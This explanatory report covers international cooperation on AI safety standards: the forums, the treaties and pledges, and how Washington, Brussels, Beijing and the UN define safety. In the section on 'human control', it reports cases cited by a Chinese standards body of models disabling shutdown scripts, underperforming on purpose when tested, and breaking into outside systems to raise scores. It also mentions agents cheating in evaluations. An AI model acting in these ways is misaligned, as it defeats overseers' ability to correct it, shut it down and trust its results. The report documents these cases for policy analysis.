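# International cooperation on AI safety standards and why governments disagree about which norms to share

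## The bodies, the instruments and the basic terms

International cooperation on AI safety is the attempt by governments to agree on how companies should test, release and control advanced artificial intelligence, and on what governments should tell each other about its dangers. It took its present form in November 2023, when delegates from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. Since then, governments have signed several declarations and a human-rights treaty, set up a scientific panel at the United Nations and founded an organisation in Shanghai, and the United States and China have begun a dialogue. Governments have not agreed on common rules for the most capable models, and some, especially the United States, doubt that such rules should exist.

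### Frontier models and national borders

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and operating a computer, where older systems did a single job such as reading number plates. The definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the class without changing. Lawmakers need a firmer test, and they have chosen different ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. In the United States, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that creates a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening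 US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A model may count under one test and not the other, and because the American process is classified, outsiders have no good way to compare the two.

AI risks cross borders because AI models do. Users reach most frontier models over the internet, so someone in one country can use a model from a second country to attack a hospital's computers in a third. No government can recall the copies of an open-weight model, which is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. A model that escapes its developer's control could also act on any system its network connection reaches. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the risk of misuse when he spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models at work in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,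 Bessent says*, 2026). As a defence, he proposed that American laboratories keep their technological lead.

Most governments face risks from AI models whose developers they cannot inspect, because the computing power for AI is concentrated in the United States and China. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no such centre. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel puts the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent.

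Governments can still protect themselves to some extent through their own laws and policies. A government with a large market can make compliance a condition of sale. The AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that offers a model in the European Union, wherever the developer is based. A government can also strengthen its defences. Trump's June order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, which helps no matter whose model an attacker uses. But neither measure binds a developer that sells nothing in the country, even if somebody abroad uses its model to attack that country. This gap is the main argument for shared norms, which can close it only if the countries that host the developers follow them.

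### Five kinds of instrument

Diplomats and journalists often use "rules", "standards" and "norms" as if they were one thing. The differences matter for everything that follows.

- A norm is a shared expectation about what states or companies should do, whether or not any law contains it, such as the understanding between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI.
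- A voluntary commitment is a public pledge by a state or company that no court or regulator can enforce as such, like the promise of sixteen companies in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their frontier models.
- A technical standard is a document from a standards body that specifies how to build, manage or test something, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it; ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, is one.
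- A domestic law binds people and companies within a jurisdiction, and the AI Act belongs here even though its jurisdiction spans the whole European Union.
- A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it under international law, for instance the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The military example shows how loose a norm can be. In a single interview, Bessent described it first as human involvement in "any military decisions" and then as a bar on launching a "major military operation" without a human. The second version would allow smaller operations to be launched without one. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the same meeting, reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control but includes nothing specific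 about military decisions. So the two governments share some expectation, but its exact wording comes only from Bessent.

Whether an instrument is legally binding is separate from how much it demands. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the organisation's founding agreement as a treaty. The provisions reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) cover the organisation's seat, principles and aims, but include no test that a developer must pass before releasing a model. A company can commit to more than that in a voluntary pledge. Legally binding rules can also change. In 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, while the act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August.

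### Terms for testing, warning and trade

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, used to judge its risks. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. Trump's June order added a second route, under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether this route will connect to CAISI's testing or run separately. A foreign institute therefore can't be sure whose results it would be comparing with its own.

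Two governments that trust each other's testing enough can agree on mutual recognition, which means each accepts the other's tests or certificates as equal to its own. Camelli and de Mooij propose that the UN develop templates for such agreements. Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, is harder to arrange. It has to work even when that party would prefer to cheat.

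An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. An incident channel is an agreed line of communication that one government uses to warn another of a serious incident. The channel depends on the sender's willingness to use it, so it cannot replace verification.

Capacity-building is help for countries to obtain the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Export controls are laws that restrict the sale of technology abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips. Bessent said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, under licence, was the H200, from the company's second tier. Safety talks and trade talks also overlap. China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue with the United States within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US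 hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

A track-two dialogue consists of unofficial talks among experts from different countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. Participants can try out ideas that officials could not yet propose.

### From Bletchley to December 2026

- November 2023: At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union, with both the United States and China among them, declared that frontier AI could cause serious harm and that its risks called for cooperation.
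- May 2024: At the Seoul summit companies made their safety commitments, and a group of governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature, and UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for new UN bodies on AI.
- February 2025: At the Paris summit the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a declaration that China, India and dozens of other countries supported.
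- July 2025: Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the annual AI conference in Shanghai.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325.
- February 2026: India hosted the fourth summit of the Bletchley series in New Delhi.
- May 2026: Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, a meeting that Fudan University (2026) credits with helping to bring AI into the two countries' strategic dialogue.
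- July 2026: The UN held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and on 16 July 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization.
- September 2026: During Xi's state visit to the United States the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, both of which appear in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).
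- November 2026: China became the first founding member to approve the Shanghai organisation's agreement, and Trump spoke against global AI rules at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.
- December 2026: Trump and Xi were due to meet again in the middle of the month, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Four questions behind the disputes

Governments disagree mostly about what a shared norm should cover, how binding it should be, who should decide on it, and what governments and companies should disclose to each other.

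Governments and most other groups have different priorities for what AI cooperation should cover. Tanner and colleagues report that, in the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN gathered before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments can also differ on what to call the subject. The Chinese text from September sets up an "AI Dialogue". The White House fact sheet quoted in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and presents that term as one both sides had accepted.

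The European Union has passed binding AI legislation, while the United States relies mainly on voluntary arrangements at the federal level. Trump took a similar position internationally in November, when he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Which governments decide on AI norms depends partly on which are invited to the talks. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance, and see this as a reason for the UN to lead. The United States has gathered its own partners, and 34 other countries joined it in signing a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI at a June 2026 meeting in Washington on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. China's new organisation offers a third venue.

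Disclosure is the most delicate of the four for rivals, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability can also show how to produce it. American and Chinese officials still plan to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

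### The forums

According to Camelli and de Mooij, there were 2,220 AI-governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025. Most of the debate about frontier models takes place in nine forums.

The UN's Global Dialogue is open to every member state, but its members designed it for discussion, not for negotiating a text. It received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Participants in a July 2026 expert meeting, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel's mandate runs for three years. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

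The Shanghai organisation has grown since the signing, from 29 founding members in July, according to Xinhua, to 38 members in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). In November it was still preparing to become fully operational.

The dialogue between the United States and China has the weakest legal basis of the nine. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, observed that the September summit closed without a formal AI agreement. Afterwards, one government published a fact sheet and the other published a list of "deliverables and understandings".

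| Forum | Members | Notable absentees | Output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states, with companies, academics and civil society taking part | None, though the United States took part only at working level in 2026 | Discussion and exchange of practices | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | States as such have no seats | Annual report and shorter thematic briefs, without policy recommendations | None |
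| AI summits (Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi) | Varies with the host | The United States and United Kingdom did not sign the Paris declaration | Declarations and company pledges | None; political declarations and voluntary commitments |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part | China, India and Russia | Leaders' declarations; the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies report on their practices | None |
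| OECD | Mostly high-income democracies, including the United States and Japan | China, India and Russia | AI Principles of 2019, revised in 2024 | Non-binding recommendation |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; its AI convention is also open to others | China and Russia | Framework Convention on AI | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union | China was not a founding member | Joint testing and shared methods | None |
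| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members in November 2026, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan | The United States | Founding agreement; planned partnerships and capacity-building | Treaty, subject to approval by each state |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Every other state, including American allies | Exchange of views; agreement to set up an incident channel | None; a political understanding |

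## What counts as "safety" in Washington, Brussels, Beijing and the United Nations

American, European and Chinese officials all worry that AI could help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. They disagree about what else counts as "safety". Chinese rules also cover political speech, European law covers fundamental rights, and the UN's usual formula includes economic development. Some of the disagreement is about policy and some comes from translation, and the two are easy to confuse.

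### Four official lists

Companies may sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way of complying with the AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers severe risks from the most capable models, requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, defined as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society. The European Commission mentioned fundamental rights first in a press release about the code, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The chapter deals only with models, so other parts of the AI Act apply if an employer's recruitment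 software discriminates against women.

The American list comes from the remit of CAISI, the government's testing centre, which the Trump administration has since renamed CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, its staff are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They also examine rival countries' models for backdoors and "malign foreign influence". The centre has other tasks that have little to do with safety, such as guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and helping ensure American dominance of international standards. The remit doesn't mention discrimination, privacy, human rights or loss of control, though "such as" leaves room for the last, and the centre has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

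China has by far the longest list of risks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), sorts them into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself and include invented answers, biased algorithms, poisoned training data and models that deceive their testers. Application risks come from use, such as agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people and automated cyberattacks. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, and extend to AI that escapes human control.

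The committee has revised the framework every year since 2024. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the changes in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The first version concentrated on inherent and application risks, the second added effects on employment and ethics, and the third lists agents and robots separately because an agent's online actions can now have physical consequences. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in version 2.0 about abuse of open-weight models and loss of control. That version also covered the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a standard.

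One AI safety risk in the Chinese framework has no counterpart elsewhere. Under supply-chain risks, TC260 warns that some countries use technological monopolies and export controls to hold back others' development and cut off their chips, software and services. It names no country, but the description fits American chip policy, which Washington defends on grounds of national security.

The UN uses a general formula for AI safety, "safe, secure and trustworthy". The General Assembly adopted it in a March 2024 resolution on AI for sustainable development, which the United States led and China co-sponsored (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). The same words appear in the title of President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In the resolution, member states said such systems should be reliable, explainable, inclusive,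 respectful of human rights and privacy, and oriented towards sustainable development. They limited the formula to non-military AI and set no test for meeting it.

By July 2026 the UN was using the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" more narrowly. It was one of four themes at the Geneva dialogue, where the gap between rich and poor countries and the protection of human rights were separate themes. Secretary-General António Guterres also named safety as one of four priorities, alongside human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

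In the table below, "absent" means only that the text does not name the subject. The government may cover it in other laws.

| Subject | US centre's remit | EU code | Chinese framework and content rules | UN formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Named in version 2.0 | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Only the general word "secure" |
| Loss of human control | Absent, though the centre works on related problems | Named | Named | Human oversight |
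| Discrimination | Absent | Part of fundamental rights | Named | Part of human rights |
| Political content | Only influence through rivals' models | Only large-scale manipulation | Named; providers must block banned content | Absent |
| Human rights | Absent | Named | Lawful rights and interests of the public | Named |
| Development and access to technology | American dominance of standards | Absent | Innovation is the first priority; export controls count as a risk | Named |

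### *Anquan* and the control of content

English separates safety, which is protection from accidents and unintended harm, from security, which is protection from deliberate attack. Chinese uses one word for both, *anquan* (安全), much as German uses *Sicherheit*. The Chinese terms for national security, food safety and cybersecurity all contain *anquan*, and translators have to choose an English word each time. The full translated title of China's national standard for chatbots and similar services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), contains both "Cybersecurity" and "Basic Safety Requirements", with *anquan* translated as "security" in the first and "safety" in the second. State media also use both words. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, uses "safety" for a framework but "security" for the earlier version in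 a link.

A Chinese document on "AI safety" may therefore concern accidents, hacking or the protection of the state. Protection of the state matters most for foreign developers. Under China's interim measures of 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values". Their services may not produce content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. The same article requires companies to prevent discrimination, a concern that European regulators share, though they reject the political restrictions.

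TC260 turned these prohibitions into a test. Its 2024 document, the forerunner of the national standard, required companies to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. A model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set had to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, which suggests that regulators want models to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse to discuss it.

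### What the renamed institutes changed

The United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The old and new names can be translated identically into Chinese, which uses the word 安全 (anquan) for both "safety" and "security".

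The American institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a broader shift in vocabulary at the time, with the administration avoiding the word "safety" and Vice President JD Vance dismissing "hand-wringing" about it. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

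The second change seems to have been almost entirely a change of wording. The Commerce Department's 2025 statement listed the same three examples of demonstrable risk for the centre and set out the same system of voluntary agreements with developers. The current remit repeats most of that text with "SI" in place of "AI".

Much of the testing also continued after the first change. In November 2024, before Trump returned to office, the institute had set up a taskforce on national-security risks with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The taskforce kept growing after the institute was renamed and included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. MacKenzie's statement for an advocacy group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, also says the core mission continues. In January 2026 the centre asked for evidence on how to secure AI agents, according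 to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). NIST reports that the centre is now seeking comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user, and still tests models jointly with the British institute.

Both governments dropped mainly the social side of safety. Biden's order had dealt at length with bias in automated decisions, and neither institute now treats that as a priority. A foreign government can expect much the same expertise on weapons and hacking as before, but it will have to look elsewhere for a partner to test for discrimination.

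### How much American and Chinese documents overlap

To compare the two countries, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from government bodies, the Chinese Communist Party, companies and a few others, such as legal scholars. They left out international declarations to see how each country sets its priorities for a domestic audience. Bilingual researchers went through the texts line by line and marked 430 passages with categories of risk and governance adapted from AGORA, a database of AI policies. Two co-authors then independently graded the overlap in each category and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that the two sides agreed in part but with important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

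American and Chinese documents agreed most strongly on the risks of ordinary product quality, with both wanting AI to be reliable and transparent to its users. Agreement was moderate on discrimination, poor explainability, weak cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. Among dangerous capabilities, there was fairly strong agreement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some on malware. American documents discussed persuasion, self-replication and evasion of human oversight much more often than Chinese ones.

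Governments agree less about weapons than they appear to. A state-linked Chinese research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tested models on hazardous chemicals but classified the subject as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. In that framing, the danger is that a model produces forbidden text. Under Biden's order, the question was instead how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A model might pass a test for forbidden text by refusing every question that mentions a weapon, yet still help with a laboratory problem described in neutral terms.

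The sample is also a problem, because companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages (48 percent) but only 22 of the 189 American ones (12 percent). To some extent, the study compares Chinese companies with the American government. It also acknowledges that its American evidence relies heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. I would be surprised if the same study produced the same grades today, because TC260 now treats loss of control at length and the American centre's remit omits discrimination.

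The paper recommended that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities relevant to national security, and that standards bodies separately take up reliability and robustness. This division still makes sense because reliability matters to anyone who sells AI abroad, and experts can discuss it without revealing how to build a weapon.

### Safety or capacity first

The UN's six-month consultation before the Geneva dialogue showed a different split, with governments putting capacity-building first and most other groups putting safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly, Tanner and colleagues report.

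For a government with no large data centres and few specialists, safety depends partly on capacity. It can't check whether a model gives dangerous biological advice if it has nobody to run the test. The UN's scientific panel takes a similar view, listing the ability to govern AI, along with infrastructure and talent, among the things poorer countries lack. Chinese officials also link capacity to safety. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write Framework 3.0, presented help for the Global South as part of China's contribution to AI safety governance.

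But capacity-building can also mean access to chips and models, which does not improve safety by itself. The two priorities can conflict here. Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

The consultation is weak evidence about any particular country. It treats governments as one group, so the result could reflect the priorities of the many states without frontier AI developers, even if Washington or Brussels ranked theirs differently. A government that ranked capacity first may also have ranked safety a close second.

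### One model under four definitions

Suppose a company releases a chatbot that reliably refuses to help with biological weapons but freely answers political questions, including ones about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

The American centre would come closest to calling the chatbot safe. The chatbot does well on biosecurity, and testers would then check hacking and chemical weapons. Its political answers would not matter if the developer were American, but they might if the developer were Chinese, because in 2025 the centre compared how often American models and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. A Chinese chatbot that spoke freely about Tiananmen would presumably do well on that measure.

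In Brussels, the refusals would address only part of one of the four named risks. The developer would still have to assess loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. The chatbot could answer political questions freely unless its answers were meant to mislead voters on a large scale or broke some other law.

If the Chinese public could use the chatbot, it would fail in Beijing because of its political answers, even though it is cautious about biology. The company could not solve the problem by blocking politics altogether, because the model might then refuse too many of the questions it is supposed to answer.

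The UN has no body that could rule on whether the chatbot is safe. Its formula covers human rights, including freedom of expression, which favours the chatbot. But China co-sponsored the resolution and still requires the political controls, so agreement on the formula evidently did not settle how to apply it.

The two sides would therefore be unable to reach a mutual recognition agreement for the whole chatbot. An agreement on the biological tests alone seems more feasible, provided both sides measured the help a model gives and did not just count forbidden words.

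### Two meanings of "human control"

"Human control" seems to be the easiest phrase for rivals to share. At the White House in September 2026, Xi called for AI development that is "always under human control". A day earlier, Bengio had told the Security Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and Pakistan's foreign minister had asked states to "retain human judgment and control". Roytburg found that Xi's line echoed theirs nearly word for word, though the speakers may have meant different things by it.

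In one sense, human control means control over a model's behaviour, so that people can correct the model and shut it down without it evading them. Bengio's word "demonstrably" suggests this sense, because it requires proof about the model. The United States and China both accepted this sense at Bletchley in 2023, where they recognised risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a passage reprinted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). TC260 is more specific, citing reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, performed badly on purpose when they detected a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. Western safety researchers look for the same failures, which makes it hard to dismiss China's use of "human control" as a cover for censorship.

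In the other sense, human control means that a person, not a machine, makes the decision. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026 also concerns this kind of control, and the Pakistani minister's "judgment" probably does too.

A government can have one kind of control without the other. A targeting system that follows every command and shuts down when told to is under control in the first sense, even if it selects targets with no person involved. If an officer approves every strike, there is control in the second sense, even when the model advising him hides information from him. Testers check for the first kind by trying to shut a model down and looking for deception, but to verify the second, inspectors would have to learn who authorised what, which armed forces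 rarely show to rivals.

Chinese policy also uses the related word *kekong* (可控), "controllable". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the aim of Framework 2.0 as "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI. Chinese officials have long paired *anquan* with *kekong* in rules on computer equipment, where "secure and controllable" often meant less dependence on foreign suppliers. TC260 repeats the pair in Framework 3.0, which covers both runaway models and foreign export controls, so readers cannot tell from the words alone which kind of control an official means.

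Trump took a different view again on the morning of Xi's visit, writing that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice. Prosecutors can punish a company after its model has caused harm, but they can't switch the model off while it is evading its operators. The two governments would have to specify which decisions require a person and which shutdown and deception tests a model must pass before "human control" could guide what either of them does.

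## How binding a shared norm should be

Even if governments agreed on what safety means, they would still have to decide what happens to a company or state that breaks the rules. Under today's instruments, the consequences for the developer of a general-purpose model range from none to a fine of 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The heaviest penalties are in the European Union's AI Act, which is the law of a single bloc. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but it has not taken effect and does not provide for fines.

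| Instrument | Who must follow it | Main duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisations that choose to report | Describe their practices in a public questionnaire | None |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and keep to it | Public criticism |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI | Talks among the member states |
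| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any developer that offers such a model in the EU | Document the model; for the most capable, also test it and reduce severe risks | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Reporting under the Hiroshima process

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A reporting framework launched on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and gave outsiders their first regular way to see what companies were doing about the code. The framework is a questionnaire on subjects such as risk identification, information security, governance and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not certify them, according to CADE's *OECD introduces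 reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The framework requires only truthful answers, so a company can comply with it even if it reports doing very little.

By late 2025, 24 organisations had filed reports, according to UDLAP, a Mexican university. The OECD revised the framework in May 2026, mainly to make it easier for small and medium-sized businesses to take part. It also aligned the questions with several existing risk management systems so that companies' answers would be easier to compare across them (OECD, 2026). Companies had to file by 1 September for their reports to count in the next review.

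If more small businesses took part, there would be more reports but little more information about frontier models, which only a few large companies build. The process also seems to have lost some political attention. The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations in Évian in June, a few weeks after the update, and Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima process in the leaders' texts.

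### The Seoul commitments and how companies kept them

The companies that signed at Seoul in May 2024 promised much more. The text, reprinted in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If a company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company had to publish a framework covering these points by the February 2025 Paris summit.

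Each company sets its own thresholds. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details from the public. The text sets no penalty for breaking a commitment and names nobody to decide whether a company has done so.

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by early 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Six had published none: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Inflection AI from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices such as phones. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*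 (2025) found that eight of the twenty had still failed to honour the pledge.

Publishing a framework is the one step that is easy to check, and 60 percent of the companies did it. The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that much of the gap comes from choice rather than technical limits. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also graded companies on keeping the Seoul promises, and its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic, according to Journal of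 Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

Nuclear power may be an unfair standard for a young industry, and a company may do more or less in practice than its framework promises. But the frameworks also fall short of the Seoul text, under which it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies wrote of "severe" or "acceptable" risk without describing what would count as either, and most said only that they "may consider" a pause or would pause "as appropriate", so an outsider can't tell whether a company has broken its promise.

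Companies also had a mixed record of keeping earlier voluntary commitments, according to an update on safeguards from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' weights, the trained parameters a thief would need in order to copy a model.

### A human-rights treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe's convention requires each state that joins to take measures against discrimination, breaches of privacy and other harm to human rights from AI. Each state must also give people a way to complain to the authorities and consider whether to ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights or democracy. The convention contains no thresholds for frontier models, though it requires states to have AI systems tested before first use "where appropriate" (Council of Europe, 2024).

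The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories by late October 2026, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the convention's entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified. A signature shows support, but a state takes on the convention's duties only once it has ratified and the convention has entered into force. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so four more ratifications were needed, including at least three from member states. If four signatories meeting that condition had ratified in December 2026, the convention would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

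The convention requires a state to apply all its principles to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, the state can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks, and it can switch at any time. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. A recruitment company whose software rejects disabled applicants could therefore face the convention's full principles in Norway and weaker requirements in Ukraine. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticised the lack of clarity in the rules for private companies, because these companies develop and use so much AI.

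States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. Opinio Juris pointed out that this exemption depends on the activity, not on who carries it out, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. The convention also excludes national defence. It excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, too, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. This last exemption would often cover a frontier model still in its developer's laboratory, even though developers first discover dangerous capabilities there.

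A state that broke the convention would face little more than embarrassment. Each member must report to the others within two years of joining and set up an independent body at home to oversee compliance. If one member objects to another's conduct, the two are to negotiate. The convention creates no court and imposes no fines, and any member can leave on three months' notice.

### The AI Act, its code of practice and the 2026 Omnibus

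The AI Act applies directly to companies. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk, those trained with about 10²⁵ operations or more, must also test their models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

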